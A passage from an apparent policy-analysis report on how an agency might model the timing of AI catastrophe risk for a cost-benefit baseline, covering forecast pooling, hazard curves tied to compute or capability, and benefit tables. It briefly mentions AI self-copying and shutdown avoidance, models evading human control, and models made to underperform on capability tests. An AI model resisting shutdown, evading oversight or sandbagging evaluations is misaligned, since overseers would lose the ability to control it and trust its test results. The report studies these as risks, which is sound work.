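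The groups started from different assumptions. The skeptics expected the world to change slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. These are competing views of how the world works, and an agency that can't tell which is right should treat them as a mixture.

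The agency will not learn much from waiting. If it gives the groups equal weight and assumes a constant rate for each, twenty years without a catastrophe would lower the concerned group's weight only from 50% to 48.5%, because even that group considers a catastrophe in those years unlikely. Other evidence may not resolve the disagreement quickly either. One of the best questions the participants found is whether evaluators will find dangerous abilities in AI, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer, due by 2030, to close about 5% of the gap between the groups.

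### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

An agency that wants one number from a panel of differing forecasts has three common choices: the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds. The mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of forecasters, and the median is the middle forecast. For the geometric mean of odds, the agency converts each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), takes the nth root of the product of the n odds, and converts the result back to a probability. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

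The gap is much wider for the two groups in the adversarial collaboration. The table treats each group's median as the view of everyone in it and as a forecast made at the start of 2027.

| Forecast used | By end of 2100 | 2027–2046 |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics only | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Mean | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Concerned group only | 20% | 5.9% |

The mean happens to be almost exactly 10%, the same as in the running example, and is about six times the geometric mean of odds. The median is unhelpful when the two camps are equal in size. If each camp were unanimous, the median would fall halfway between them, at about 10%, and one more participant would move it to either 0.12% or 20%.

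Surveys of less divided groups show the same problem. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 1,321 researchers answered one extinction question that had no deadline. Their median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. The half of the answers at or below 5% contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean, so the other half contributed at least 13.7.

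The version covering the next hundred years had the same median and a mean of 14.4% among 655 researchers. At a constant rate, the median gives a 1.0% chance of catastrophe over twenty years, and the mean gives 3.1%. Converting each answer to a twenty-year risk before averaging gives about 4.0%, if the answers follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1) with the survey's mean and standard deviation. Using a mean instead of the median therefore raises the result by a factor of three or four. By comparison, replacing the constant rate with a piecewise hazard raised the figure for LEAP's rapid-progress forecasts by a factor of 1.5, from 2.8% to 4.2%.

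### Which number the benefits calculation needs

To calculate expected benefits, an agency needs the mean of the forecasters' probabilities for each year. Each year's benefit is proportional to that year's probability, so using the mean probability gives the same answer as calculating the benefit for each forecaster and averaging the results. Using the mean probability doesn't work if the rule's effect depends on which forecasters are right. If the rule would do less good in a world as dangerous as the concerned group expects, the agency has to calculate the benefit separately for each view and then average.

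The mean also keeps the yearly figures consistent with the total, because yearly means always add up to the mean of the forecasters' totals. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay that argues against the geometric mean of odds, gives an example with three experts and three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives every outcome 32.5%, so the total is 97.5% instead of 100%. An agency that used this method to divide a catastrophe's probability among twenty years would have the same problem, since the catastrophe can happen in only one of them. Yearly medians don't generally add up to the total either.

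Earthquake engineers have reached the same conclusion. *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* argues that if a decision must rest on a single estimate, the mean is always preferable to the median or any other percentile, and cites cost-benefit analysis as a precedent.

Their experience also shows why the mean makes people uneasy. *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026) describes how the engineer C. Allin Cornell compared two large studies of nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. The medians were broadly similar, but one study allowed for much more uncertainty and so had a significantly higher mean. A regulated company could fairly complain that one team's uncertainty had raised its costs. Cornell proposed multiplying the median by a ratio of mean to median from studies with better-supported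 uncertainty. An agency that has only LEAP's published medians would lack grounds for using the AI Impacts ratio of about three, because nothing shows that the forecasts of LEAP's panel are equally skewed.

Some analysts prefer medians because a few careless answers can dominate a mean when the true probability is tiny. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, so the mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. Another commenter points out that the tenth person is sometimes the only one who has checked the facts. Nobody can yet tell whether the researchers who give high probabilities of AI catastrophe are careless or better informed.

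Other commenters also report that, on yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the median and the geometric mean of odds both consistently score better than the mean. This supports using the median, but the evidence comes from resolved questions, few of which can resemble a catastrophe that most people consider unlikely. A method can score well on ordinary questions and still discard the minority view that accounts for most of the expected loss.

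The geometric mean of odds gives more weight to very low forecasts, which helps if the people who make them know something and hurts if they are overconfident. A single answer of zero makes the pooled probability zero, so Adamczewski found the method unusable for AI Impacts' timeline data. Replacing the extreme answers with a minimum and maximum fixes this, but the chosen limits then largely determine the result. Adamczewski settled on the median, with very low confidence that it was better than the mean, partly because it gives the same curve whether one pools probabilities or dates. Similarly, with constant rates and an odd number of forecasters, the median gives the same window probability whether the agency pools the forecasts first or converts them to yearly rates first.

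Medians are sometimes less stable than means. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) gave people at a Harvard talk about AI and extinction a version of the AI Impacts question, with probability ranges as the answer options. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the talk, the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, calculated from range midpoints, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

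The audience's estimates were also far above the AI researchers', whichever average one uses, probably in large part because the audience chose to attend. So the choice of panel can matter as much as the method an agency uses to pool the answers. The adversarial collaboration's 10.1% depends on recruiting equal numbers from each side, and giving the concerned group a quarter of the weight would lower it to 5.1%. An agency that uses a mean therefore has to justify its weights, even if they are equal.

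## Tying the risk rate to AI capability and computing power

The curves so far depend only on the calendar year. But if the danger comes from what AI can do, the hazard rate should rise or fall with AI's progress, and a year of fast progress should add more risk than a year of slow progress. An agency can model this by linking the hazard rate to computing power, the arrival of a certain kind of AI, or a measure of capability.

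### Risk proportional to computing power

Computing power, or compute, is the easiest of these to count. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites a 2022 estimate that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. That is a fourfold increase each year. The simplest link makes the hazard rate proportional to compute:

h(t) = c × K(t), where K(t) = K(0) × 4ᵗ

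K(t) is compute after t years, and c is a constant chosen to give the required 10% by the end of 2100.

Under this curve, three quarters of the century's hazard falls in 2100 and almost all the rest in the few years before it. The window probability for 2027 to 2046 is about 3 × 10⁻³⁴, which is effectively zero. The premise is also impossible, since compute would have to grow by a factor of more than 10⁴⁴. Even if compute grew by only 10% a year, the window probability would be just 0.05%.

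Fixing the curve at the near end causes the opposite problem. If the hazard rate starts at 0.142% in 2027, the constant rate from the running example, and quadruples every year, the cumulative probability passes 10% during 2030 and reaches 86% by the end of 2032.

A gentler link ties the hazard rate to the logarithm of compute, so each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the rate. If compute grows at a steady percentage rate, the hazard rate rises linearly. If the hazard rate starts from zero in 2027, the window probability is 0.8%.

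In curves of this type the hazard rate never falls, so the first 20 of the 74 years can carry at most 20/74 of the total hazard, which limits the window probability to 2.8%. The LEAP panel's answers for rapid progress gave 4.2%. Taken at face value, those answers imply that the hazard rate eventually falls, even as AI keeps improving.

### Ceilings, thresholds and safety progress

One repair is to put a ceiling on the hazard rate. Once AI is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, more compute may add little to the danger. A logistic curve has this shape:

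h(t) = h_max / (1 + (K\*/K(t))ᵇ)

Here h_max is the ceiling, K\* is the amount of compute at which the hazard rate reaches half the ceiling, and b sets how steeply it rises. If compute quadruples each year and b is ½, the hazard rate doubles every year while it is far below the ceiling, then levels off. Adding it up from the start of 2027 gives:

H(t) = (h_max / ln 2) × ln[(1 + 2^(t − m)) / (1 + 2^(−m))]

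where m is the number of years until the hazard rate reaches half its ceiling. The table sets h_max so that the total is always 10% by the end of 2100.

| Hazard rate reaches half its ceiling | Ceiling per year | 2027–2046 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2030 | 0.15% | 2.5% |
| Start of 2035 | 0.16% | 1.9% |
| Start of 2045 | 0.19% | 0.44% |
| Start of 2055 | 0.23% | 0.001% |

The date when the hazard rate rises matters far more than the maximum it reaches. If b is very large, the curve becomes a threshold, with a hazard rate of zero until compute passes K\* and a constant rate afterward. If compute passes K\* at the start of 2037, the result is the 1.6% calculated earlier for dangerous systems that first appear that year.

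Progress in safety can make the hazard rate fall. Suppose better AI raises the hazard rate at a rate a, and better safety methods lower it at a rate s:

h(t) = h(0) × exp((a − s) × t)

The window probability depends on the difference between a and s. It is 0.5% if a is larger by 0.05 a year, and 6.6% if s is larger by the same amount. Both rates could be many times larger than this difference, so a modest error in either could reverse the result. For example, if the hazard rate would otherwise quadruple each year along with compute, it would still rise by 42% a year after the 64% yearly cut from safety research in the takeoff models described earlier.

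### When AGI arrives and how risky its arrival is

Forecasters have thought much more about when AGI will arrive than about how danger varies with compute. An agency can use their dates by splitting the risk in two:

p(k) = A(k) × c(k)

A(k) is the probability that AGI arrives in year k, and c(k) is the probability that an arrival in that year leads to catastrophe. In the simplest version, any catastrophe happens in the year AGI arrives, and c is the same for every year.

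The 80% chance of AGI before 2100 mentioned earlier comes from LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, if AGI arrives, the median expert sees a 25% chance of it by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Drawing a straight line between the 2039 and 2050 estimates gives 41% by the end of 2046. Multiplying by 80% gives a 33% chance of AGI within the analysis period.

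The running example's 10% requires one in eight arrivals to end in catastrophe, because 12.5% of 80% is 10%. The window probability is then 12.5% of 33%, or 4.1%. This is close to the 4.2% from LEAP's forecasts of mass death under rapid progress, even though the two calculations use different questions. The agreement isn't strong confirmation, because many of the same people answered both questions and the 12.5% was chosen to fit the total.

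The calculation is sensitive to any delay between AGI's arrival and the catastrophe. With a five-year delay, only arrivals by the end of 2041 would count, and the window probability would fall to 3.0%. The LEAP question may also give too late a date for AGI, because a majority of a panel could take years to agree that it exists.

The AI safety leaders surveyed before a summit in February 2026 expect AGI much sooner. Their median date was 2030 for a 25% chance and 2033 for a 50% chance. These dates are for AI that could automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones, and several respondents said they would have given earlier dates for computer work alone. The survey didn't cover probabilities above 50%, so later values have to be extrapolated. If the yearly chance of AGI arriving, given that it hasn't yet, stays at the rate implied between 2030 and 2033, the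 chance of arrival by the end of 2046 is 91%. If that rate halves after 2033, the chance is 79%. In both cases arrival by 2100 is nearly certain, so a 10% risk on arrival gives the required total, and the window probability is between 8% and 9%.

The risk on arrival may depend on when AGI arrives. In the same survey, leaders who expected AGI earlier tended to give a higher probability of extinction or disempowerment, with a correlation of −0.25 between date and risk. This correlation is weak and compares different people, so it doesn't show that any one of them thinks an early arrival is more dangerous than a late one. But LEAP's experts did make that kind of judgment when they put the risk by 2100 five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. If arrivals by 2046 are twice as dangerous as later ones, LEAP's dates give a window probability of 5.8% instead of 4.1%, with the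 same 10% total.

If forecasters' estimates of the chance of AGI are correlated with their estimates of the risk on arrival, the correlation affects the combined risk, even if each forecaster thinks the risk doesn't depend on the arrival date. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2046 and a 20% risk on arrival, and another gives 20% and 5%. Their risks for the period are 12% and 1%, which average 6.5%. Multiplying the average chance of arrival, 40%, by the average risk on arrival, 12.5%, gives only 5%. An agency that has individual answers should therefore multiply each forecaster's two probabilities before averaging the results.

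| Arrival dates | Risk on arrival | AGI by end of 2046 | 2027–2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 12.5% | 33% | 4.1% |
| LEAP experts, catastrophe five years later | 12.9% | 33% | 3.0% |
| LEAP experts, arrivals by 2046 twice as risky | 17.7%, then 8.9% | 33% | 5.8% |
| Safety leaders | 10% | 79–91% | 8.0–9.1% |

### Timelines after the autumn of 2026

Both surveys are already old for this field. Regular updates from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example appeared earlier, show how quickly opinions have moved. The group's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. An August update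 changed the dates only slightly.

The November update was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028. The main reason for the update was that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

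If such an AI is certain to arrive by 2100 and its arrival has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the November forecasts imply a 3.5% to 6.5% risk of catastrophe before the end of 2027. The first year of the analysis period would then carry more risk than all twenty years combined would under a constant rate.

An agency should be wary of making this its central case. Less than three months before the update, the group's most aggressive model-based forecast gave under a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as the one Lifland and colleagues now infer from METR's report. This is a good reason to revise the model, but also to be cautious about the revision. The forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, whereas a regulatory baseline should include any slowdown that companies or other governments would bring about without the regulation.

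### State hazard and step hazard

The danger from AGI might last as long as the technology exists, but a single risk on arrival confines it to one moment. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the distinction between state risk and step risk, and notes that Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) similarly separate risk that builds up with time from risk that builds up with progress.

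State hazard is the danger of having AI of a given capability in the world. A deployed system could act against its developers' intentions on any day, so two years of use carry about twice the hazard of one. Step hazard is the danger from each advance in capability, such as training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how much capability increases, regardless of how long the increase takes.

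With LEAP's arrival dates, the window probability is 4.1% if all the risk comes in a single step when AGI arrives. If AGI instead brings a constant hazard in every year after it arrives, a rate of 0.29% a year gives the same 10% by the end of 2100. This assumes that the chance of AGI rises evenly from zero at the start of 2027 to the panel's 2039 figure. The window probability is then only 0.9%, because most of the years with AGI come after 2046.

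Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, combines both kinds of hazard in one equation:

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × exp(−S)

F is an index of capability that runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The state hazard, h(F), is the danger per month of operating a model at capability F. The step hazard per month is k(F), the danger per unit of capability gained, multiplied by dF/dt, the speed at which capability rises. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves both hazards.

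Without safety research, the cumulative hazard over the whole climb is:

H = ∫ h(F) / (dF/dt) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

The first integral is larger when progress is slow, because AI spends more months at each level, but the second doesn't depend on speed. A baseline with mostly step hazard should therefore place the risk in the years when capability advances fastest, while one with mostly state hazard should leave considerable risk in the years after an advance.

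Compute enters the model through the speed of progress. Capability rises at a rate φ(F) × (xK)^ε, where K is total compute, x is the share used for capability research, and φ(F) measures how much the current AI model speeds up that research. Gan sets ε at ½, so quadrupling the research compute doubles the speed. At full speed, F goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months. Over that period, compute grows eightfold and the speed of research 28-fold. The hazard rate rises about 250-fold, from 0.0047 a month to 1.20, so it is far from proportional to compute.

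### Where Gan's numbers come from

The model produces precise figures from inputs that are judgments. The 18 months and the 75% probability of catastrophe come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers them "for the sake of example" and says its authors are highly uncertain about how fast AI will progress and how hard it will be to control. Gan uses the same example's 40% probability under a strict safety regime to derive how far safety research reduces the hazard. Gan also assumes that state and step hazard contribute equally at full speed, and that the second half of the capability index accounts for three quarters of the hazard. Because of this last assumption, much of the hazard falls in the last three months.

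*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses 75% as the top of a range and also reports results for 25%. An agency can scale the curve down to the running example's 10% without changing its shape. If the climb starts at the beginning of 2030, about 1.2 percentage points of the risk fall in 2030 and the other 8.8 in the first half of 2031, so the whole 10% falls within the analysis period. If the climb starts at the beginning of 2046, only the first 1.2 points fall within the period.

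The climb is so short compared with twenty years that the window probability depends almost entirely on when it starts. With an uncertain starting date, the model gives about the same answer as a fixed risk on arrival. This match also depends on Gan's explicit assumption that the danger ends once AI reaches the top of the index. The danger might end there because an AI still under human control could help make its successors safe. If it continues, an agency has to add state hazard for later years.

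The model's dates also depend on competition. In the racing paper, three companies finish the climb in 18 months, while a common rule on research that served their joint interests would extend that to 69 months. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. An agency should include the accord in its baseline, since it will be in force whether or not the agency issues its rule. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, although its audits could lower the risk by increasing safety work. Even if every company spent a quarter of its compute on safety, the model's probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%.

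### A cap of 1% a month

The AI Futures Project proposes that the government could limit the existential risk each leading company creates, for example to 1% a month, as judged by independent assessors. Gan calculates that a hazard of 1% a month gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year, or a probability of about 11%. The total risk in the running example is lower than that even over 74 years.

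The cap applies to each company, so if three companies all operated at the limit, the combined hazard would be 3% a month and the probability of catastrophe within a year would be 30%. The project acknowledges that this is an enormous risk by ordinary standards, noting that US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

The cap makes sense only if the danger is concentrated in a short period. Under the constant-rate conversion, the hazard from all companies together is 0.142% a year. The cap for one company is 84 times that, so no company would ever have to act. Under Gan's curve scaled to a 10% total, three companies sharing the hazard equally would stay below the cap until about the last month of the climb. A regulator using this cap would therefore need a forecast linked to AI capability, and would have to revise it almost continuously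 near the end of the climb.

### How fast capability is growing

To use any of these curves, an agency needs data on the current level of AI capability and how fast it is improving. One widely cited measure is METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured in hours of skilled human work. When LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

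The median expert in that wave gave a 50% chance that AI would reach an eight-hour time horizon by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months and has since found faster growth among recent models. Even at the original pace, a horizon of just over three hours in May 2026 would pass eight hours in early 2027. The panel's experts seem to have expected a marked slowdown, which may also have made their AGI dates too late.

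Time horizons have a weakness as an input to a hazard curve. The AI Futures Project found it unclear what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. It now gives more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. It also tracks the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. In August the index was 161 and rising by about 15 points a year. The project models the score as a straight-line function of the logarithm of "effective compute," which counts better software as extra hardware.

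The best recent evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had access to the company's internal data for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

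Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. This counts against using raw compute as the measure of danger, because a hazard curve tied to compute would not have reflected most of the acceleration. But much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, so an agency couldn't check the estimate.

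Under the logistic curve, faster AI progress could raise the baseline. If an analyst assumed the old pace of progress and expected the hazard rate to reach half its ceiling at the start of 2045, the window probability would be 0.44%. If progress is now permanently twice as fast, AI would reach the same capability at the start of 2036, and the window probability would rise to 1.8%.

| Pace relative to the earlier trend | Hazard rate reaches half its ceiling | 2027–2046 |
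|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Start of 2045 | 0.44% |
| 1.1 | 2043 | 0.7% |
| 1.4 | 2039 | 1.2% |
| 2.0 | Start of 2036 | 1.8% |
| 2.9 | 2033 | 2.1% |

METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 therefore changes the risk by a factor of three, even with the total by 2100 held at 10%.

### Which measure of capability

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for the industry (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Lower perplexity, or equivalently lower loss, means better prediction. Companies could agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A METR employee, also quoted there, doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much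 better than compute because it also reflects gains in efficiency.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, but points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists Kaplan's other objections. Companies could change the number by adjusting how they train or test, and a limit on loss would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. It also reports Anthropic's figures for four OpenAI models:

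| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

An agency that tied the hazard rate to loss would rate GPT-4.5 the most dangerous of the four models, and GPT-4o and o1 equally dangerous. If it used the index, o3 would be the most dangerous, and o1 would score 15.5 points above GPT-4o. If the index and the ECI are comparable, that gap is about a year of progress at the pace the AI Futures Project gives for the ECI.

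In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measures the gap over time using models with published parameters. Among models with the same perplexity, ECI scores have risen 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), so roughly half of the progress wouldn't appear in perplexity. Suppose the hazard rate doubles with each year's worth of the best open models' progress on the ECI. If this trend continued for ten years at fixed perplexity, the hazard rate would rise about 37-fold, while a curve based on perplexity would stay flat. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

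The index also doesn't measure danger, since a model can gain points by improving at mathematics without getting better at evading human control, and the reverse could also happen. The AI Futures Project suggests focusing such an index on risky abilities, especially automating AI research, and warns that companies might make their models underperform on the tests. The right measure for a hazard curve depends on how the agency thinks a catastrophe would happen. Hacking skill matters most for an attack on infrastructure, while AI research skill matters most for a loss of control during rapid self-improvement.

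### The lack of data on catastrophes

The main objection to all these curves is that nobody has observed the relationship they describe. Unlike nuclear engineers, AI analysts have no record of failures from which to estimate h(F) or k(F). They have good data on compute and fairly good data on capability, but they made up the function that connects these to danger. The detailed input data could lead readers to trust the result more than they should. A curve based only on the calendar seems less likely to mislead them in this way.

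But a calendar curve also contains unstated assumptions about capability. Suppose an agency uses a constant rate of 0.142% a year. While the ECI rises by 15 points a year, the hazard is about 0.0095% per point. If progress doubles to 30 points a year and the agency keeps the same curve, the hazard falls to 0.0047% per point. The agency has then assumed that each advance became half as dangerous when progress doubled. Few experts would agree with that if asked directly. If the agency states how it links risk to capability, experts can dispute the link, and the agency can update the curve when new measurements arrive.

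This reply is convincing on its own point, but it doesn't make the invented function accurate. A curve tied to capability also has more parameters than one tied to calendar dates, which gives officials more ways to reach the answer they want.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is one piece of evidence about the early end of the curve. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026 was low, though it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A curve that assigned a large hazard to models this capable would conflict with that judgment. But METR didn't put a number on "low," and yearly risks of 0.01% and 0.142% might both qualify.

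## How much the curve changes the estimated benefits

An agency can find out how much the choice of curve matters by holding the forecast at 10% by the end of 2100, estimating the rule's benefits in dollars under each curve, and comparing them with the rule's cost.

### Six curves and one rule

Three of the six curves compared here appeared earlier: the constant rate, the piecewise hazard from the LEAP experts' rapid-progress answers, and the AGI-arrival calculation with LEAP's dates. In the fourth, the hazard rate doubles every ten years, as it might if the danger kept growing with AI's abilities and safety work never caught up. That rate starts at 0.0045% in 2027 and reaches 0.71% in 2100, with half of the total hazard in the last ten years. The other two curves put the whole 10% in a single decade, either 2030 to 2039 or 2050 to 2059, at a constant hazard rate.

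In this example, the rule still lowers each year's probability of catastrophe by a tenth, but the loss is now $20 trillion, twice the earlier figure. Complying with the rule costs $2 billion a year from 2027 to 2046. Both amounts are illustrative, and they bring the rule's benefits and costs close enough together that the choice of curve determines which is larger.

Under the constant rate, the chance of getting through 2027, 2028 and 2029 without a catastrophe is 99.57%, and the chance of one in 2030, if none has happened before, is 0.1423%. Multiplying them gives a 0.1417% chance that a catastrophe first happens in 2030. The rule removes a tenth of that, or 0.01417 percentage points, which is worth $2.83 billion if the loss is $20 trillion. Because 2030 is the fourth year, at a 3% discount rate the agency divides by 1.03⁴, or 1.1255, and gets a present value of $2.52 billion. At 7% it divides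 by 1.3108 and gets $2.16 billion. Doing the same for all twenty years and adding the results gives $42 billion at 3% and $30 billion at 7%.

The present value of the costs is $30 billion at 3% and $21 billion at 7%. The table shows the benefits of each curve minus these costs.

| Curve | 2027–2046 | Benefits at 3% | Net at 3% | Benefits at 7% | Net at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All risk in 2030–2039 | 10% | $157 billion | +$127 billion | $115 billion | +$94 billion |
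| LEAP piecewise, rapid progress | 4.2% | $63 billion | +$34 billion | $46 billion | +$25 billion |
| AGI arrival, LEAP dates | 4.1% | $60 billion | +$30 billion | $42 billion | +$21 billion |
| Constant rate | 2.8% | $42 billion | +$12 billion | $30 billion | +$9 billion |
| Hazard doubles every decade | 0.19% | $2.6 billion | −$27 billion | $1.7 billion | −$19 billion |
| All risk in 2050–2059 | 0% | $0 | −$30 billion | $0 | −$21 billion |

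The rule passes comfortably under some curves and fails badly under others, even though every row uses the same forecast for 2100, the same loss and the same rule. Within each row, the discount rate doesn't change whether the rule passes.

The benefits are slightly smaller if the rule lowers the hazard rate, rather than each year's probability, by a tenth. At a 3% discount rate, they fall from $42 billion to $41 billion under the constant rate and from $157 billion to $150 billion if all the risk is in the 2030s.

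### Why the results differ

Most of the variation in estimated benefits comes from the share of the risk that falls inside the analysis period. At a 3% discount rate, the benefits are sixty times as large when the curve puts the risk in the 2030s as when the hazard doubles every decade. The probability of a catastrophe during the period is 53 times as large, and discounting accounts for the rest of the difference. On average, discounting reduces the benefits by 22% to 30% at a 3% rate and by 42% to 55% at a 7% rate, depending on the curve. These reductions are substantial but similar for all the curves that put any risk in the period.

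The discount rate has little effect on whether the rule passes because discounting reduces the costs as well as the benefits. Under the constant risk rate, both are nearly level from year to year, so the benefits are 1.4 times the costs at either discount rate. The discount rate would matter more if developers had to pay at the outset, for example to rebuild their security before they could train another model. With a single cost of $35 billion at the start of 2027, the rule would pass at 3% and fail at 7% under the constant risk rate, but it would pass at both under the LEAP piecewise curve.

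Timing within the period matters more when the risk is concentrated in a few years. At a 7% discount rate, a benefit in year 3 counts 2.8 times as much as the same benefit in year 18, and at 3% it counts 1.6 times as much. Suppose the constant rate's 2.8% window probability fell entirely in one year. At 7%, the benefits would be $46 billion if that year were 2029 and $17 billion if it were 2044. The rule costs $21 billion, so two analysts who agree on the window probability could still disagree about whether the rule passes. At 3%, it would pass in both cases.

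The length of the period matters most when a curve's risk begins after a shorter period would have ended. The next table shows benefits and costs over three periods, at a 3% discount rate.

| Curve | 2027–2036 | 2027–2046 | 2027–2066 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All risk in 2030–2039 | $116 billion | $157 billion | $157 billion |
| LEAP piecewise, rapid progress | $38 billion | $63 billion | $84 billion |
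| AGI arrival, LEAP dates | $33 billion | $60 billion | $90 billion |
| Constant rate | $24 billion | $42 billion | $64 billion |
| Hazard doubles every decade | $1.1 billion | $2.6 billion | $8.4 billion |
| All risk in 2050–2059 | $0 | $0 | $87 billion |
| Cost of the rule | $17 billion | $30 billion | $46 billion |

Extending the period to 2066 changes the result only if the risk is concentrated in the 2050s. In that case the rule also passes at a 7% discount rate, with benefits of $30 billion and costs of $27 billion. Under the doubling curve, a longer period doesn't help, because the yearly benefit stays below the $2 billion cost until 2072. Even if the analysis ran to 2100 and so included the whole 10% risk, benefits would be $37 billion and costs $59 billion at a 3% discount rate.

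The period an agency chooses for its analysis can also change the estimated costs. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan estimates what customers would lose if AI companies did safety research first and then resumed development, under a cap on monthly hazard. The least costly version of this policy costs customers about half the value of their AI services over two years, but only 4.1% over five, because the services are worth so much more in the later years that the early loss is a small part of the total.

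### Total probability compared with timing

Debates about AI risk usually concern the total probability, so the table varies both the total by 2100 and the curve to compare their effects, at a 3% discount rate. The 2% total matches the LEAP experts' answer for slow progress, and the 25% total matches the median among the AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, though their question covered a different event.

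| Probability by end of 2100 | Hazard doubles every decade | Constant rate | All risk in 2030–2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.5 billion | $8 billion | $31 billion |
| 10% | $2.6 billion | $42 billion | $157 billion |
| 25% | $7.1 billion | $112 billion | $393 billion |

Under the constant rate, raising the total chance of catastrophe from 2% to 25% multiplies the benefits by about 14. Holding the total at 10% and switching from the doubling curve to the one that puts the risk in the 2030s multiplies them by about 60. Someone who thinks a catastrophe has only a 2% chance but expects any danger in the 2030s should therefore support this rule, narrowly, since its benefits of $31 billion exceed its $30 billion cost. Someone who puts the chance at 25% but expects the hazard to double every decade should oppose it, because under that curve the total would have to be about 70% for the benefits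 to cover the cost.

This comparison depends on which values one considers plausible. Estimates of the total vary much more widely than from 2% to 25%, and the 2030s and doubling curves are fairly extreme. The choice matters less among the curves with some survey evidence. Replacing the constant rate with the LEAP piecewise curve raises the benefits by half, about as much as raising the total from 10% to 15% would.

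### When the rule takes effect

The calculations so far assume that the rule takes effect on the first day of 2027. Its best starting date also depends on the curve. If all the risk is in the 2030s, a rule that starts in 2030 has the same $157 billion in benefits at 3% as one that starts in 2027, and it costs almost $6 billion less. A rule that starts in 2035 has only $70 billion in benefits. One that starts in 2040 has no benefits because the risk has passed, but developers still pay $8 billion in present value to comply with it through 2046.

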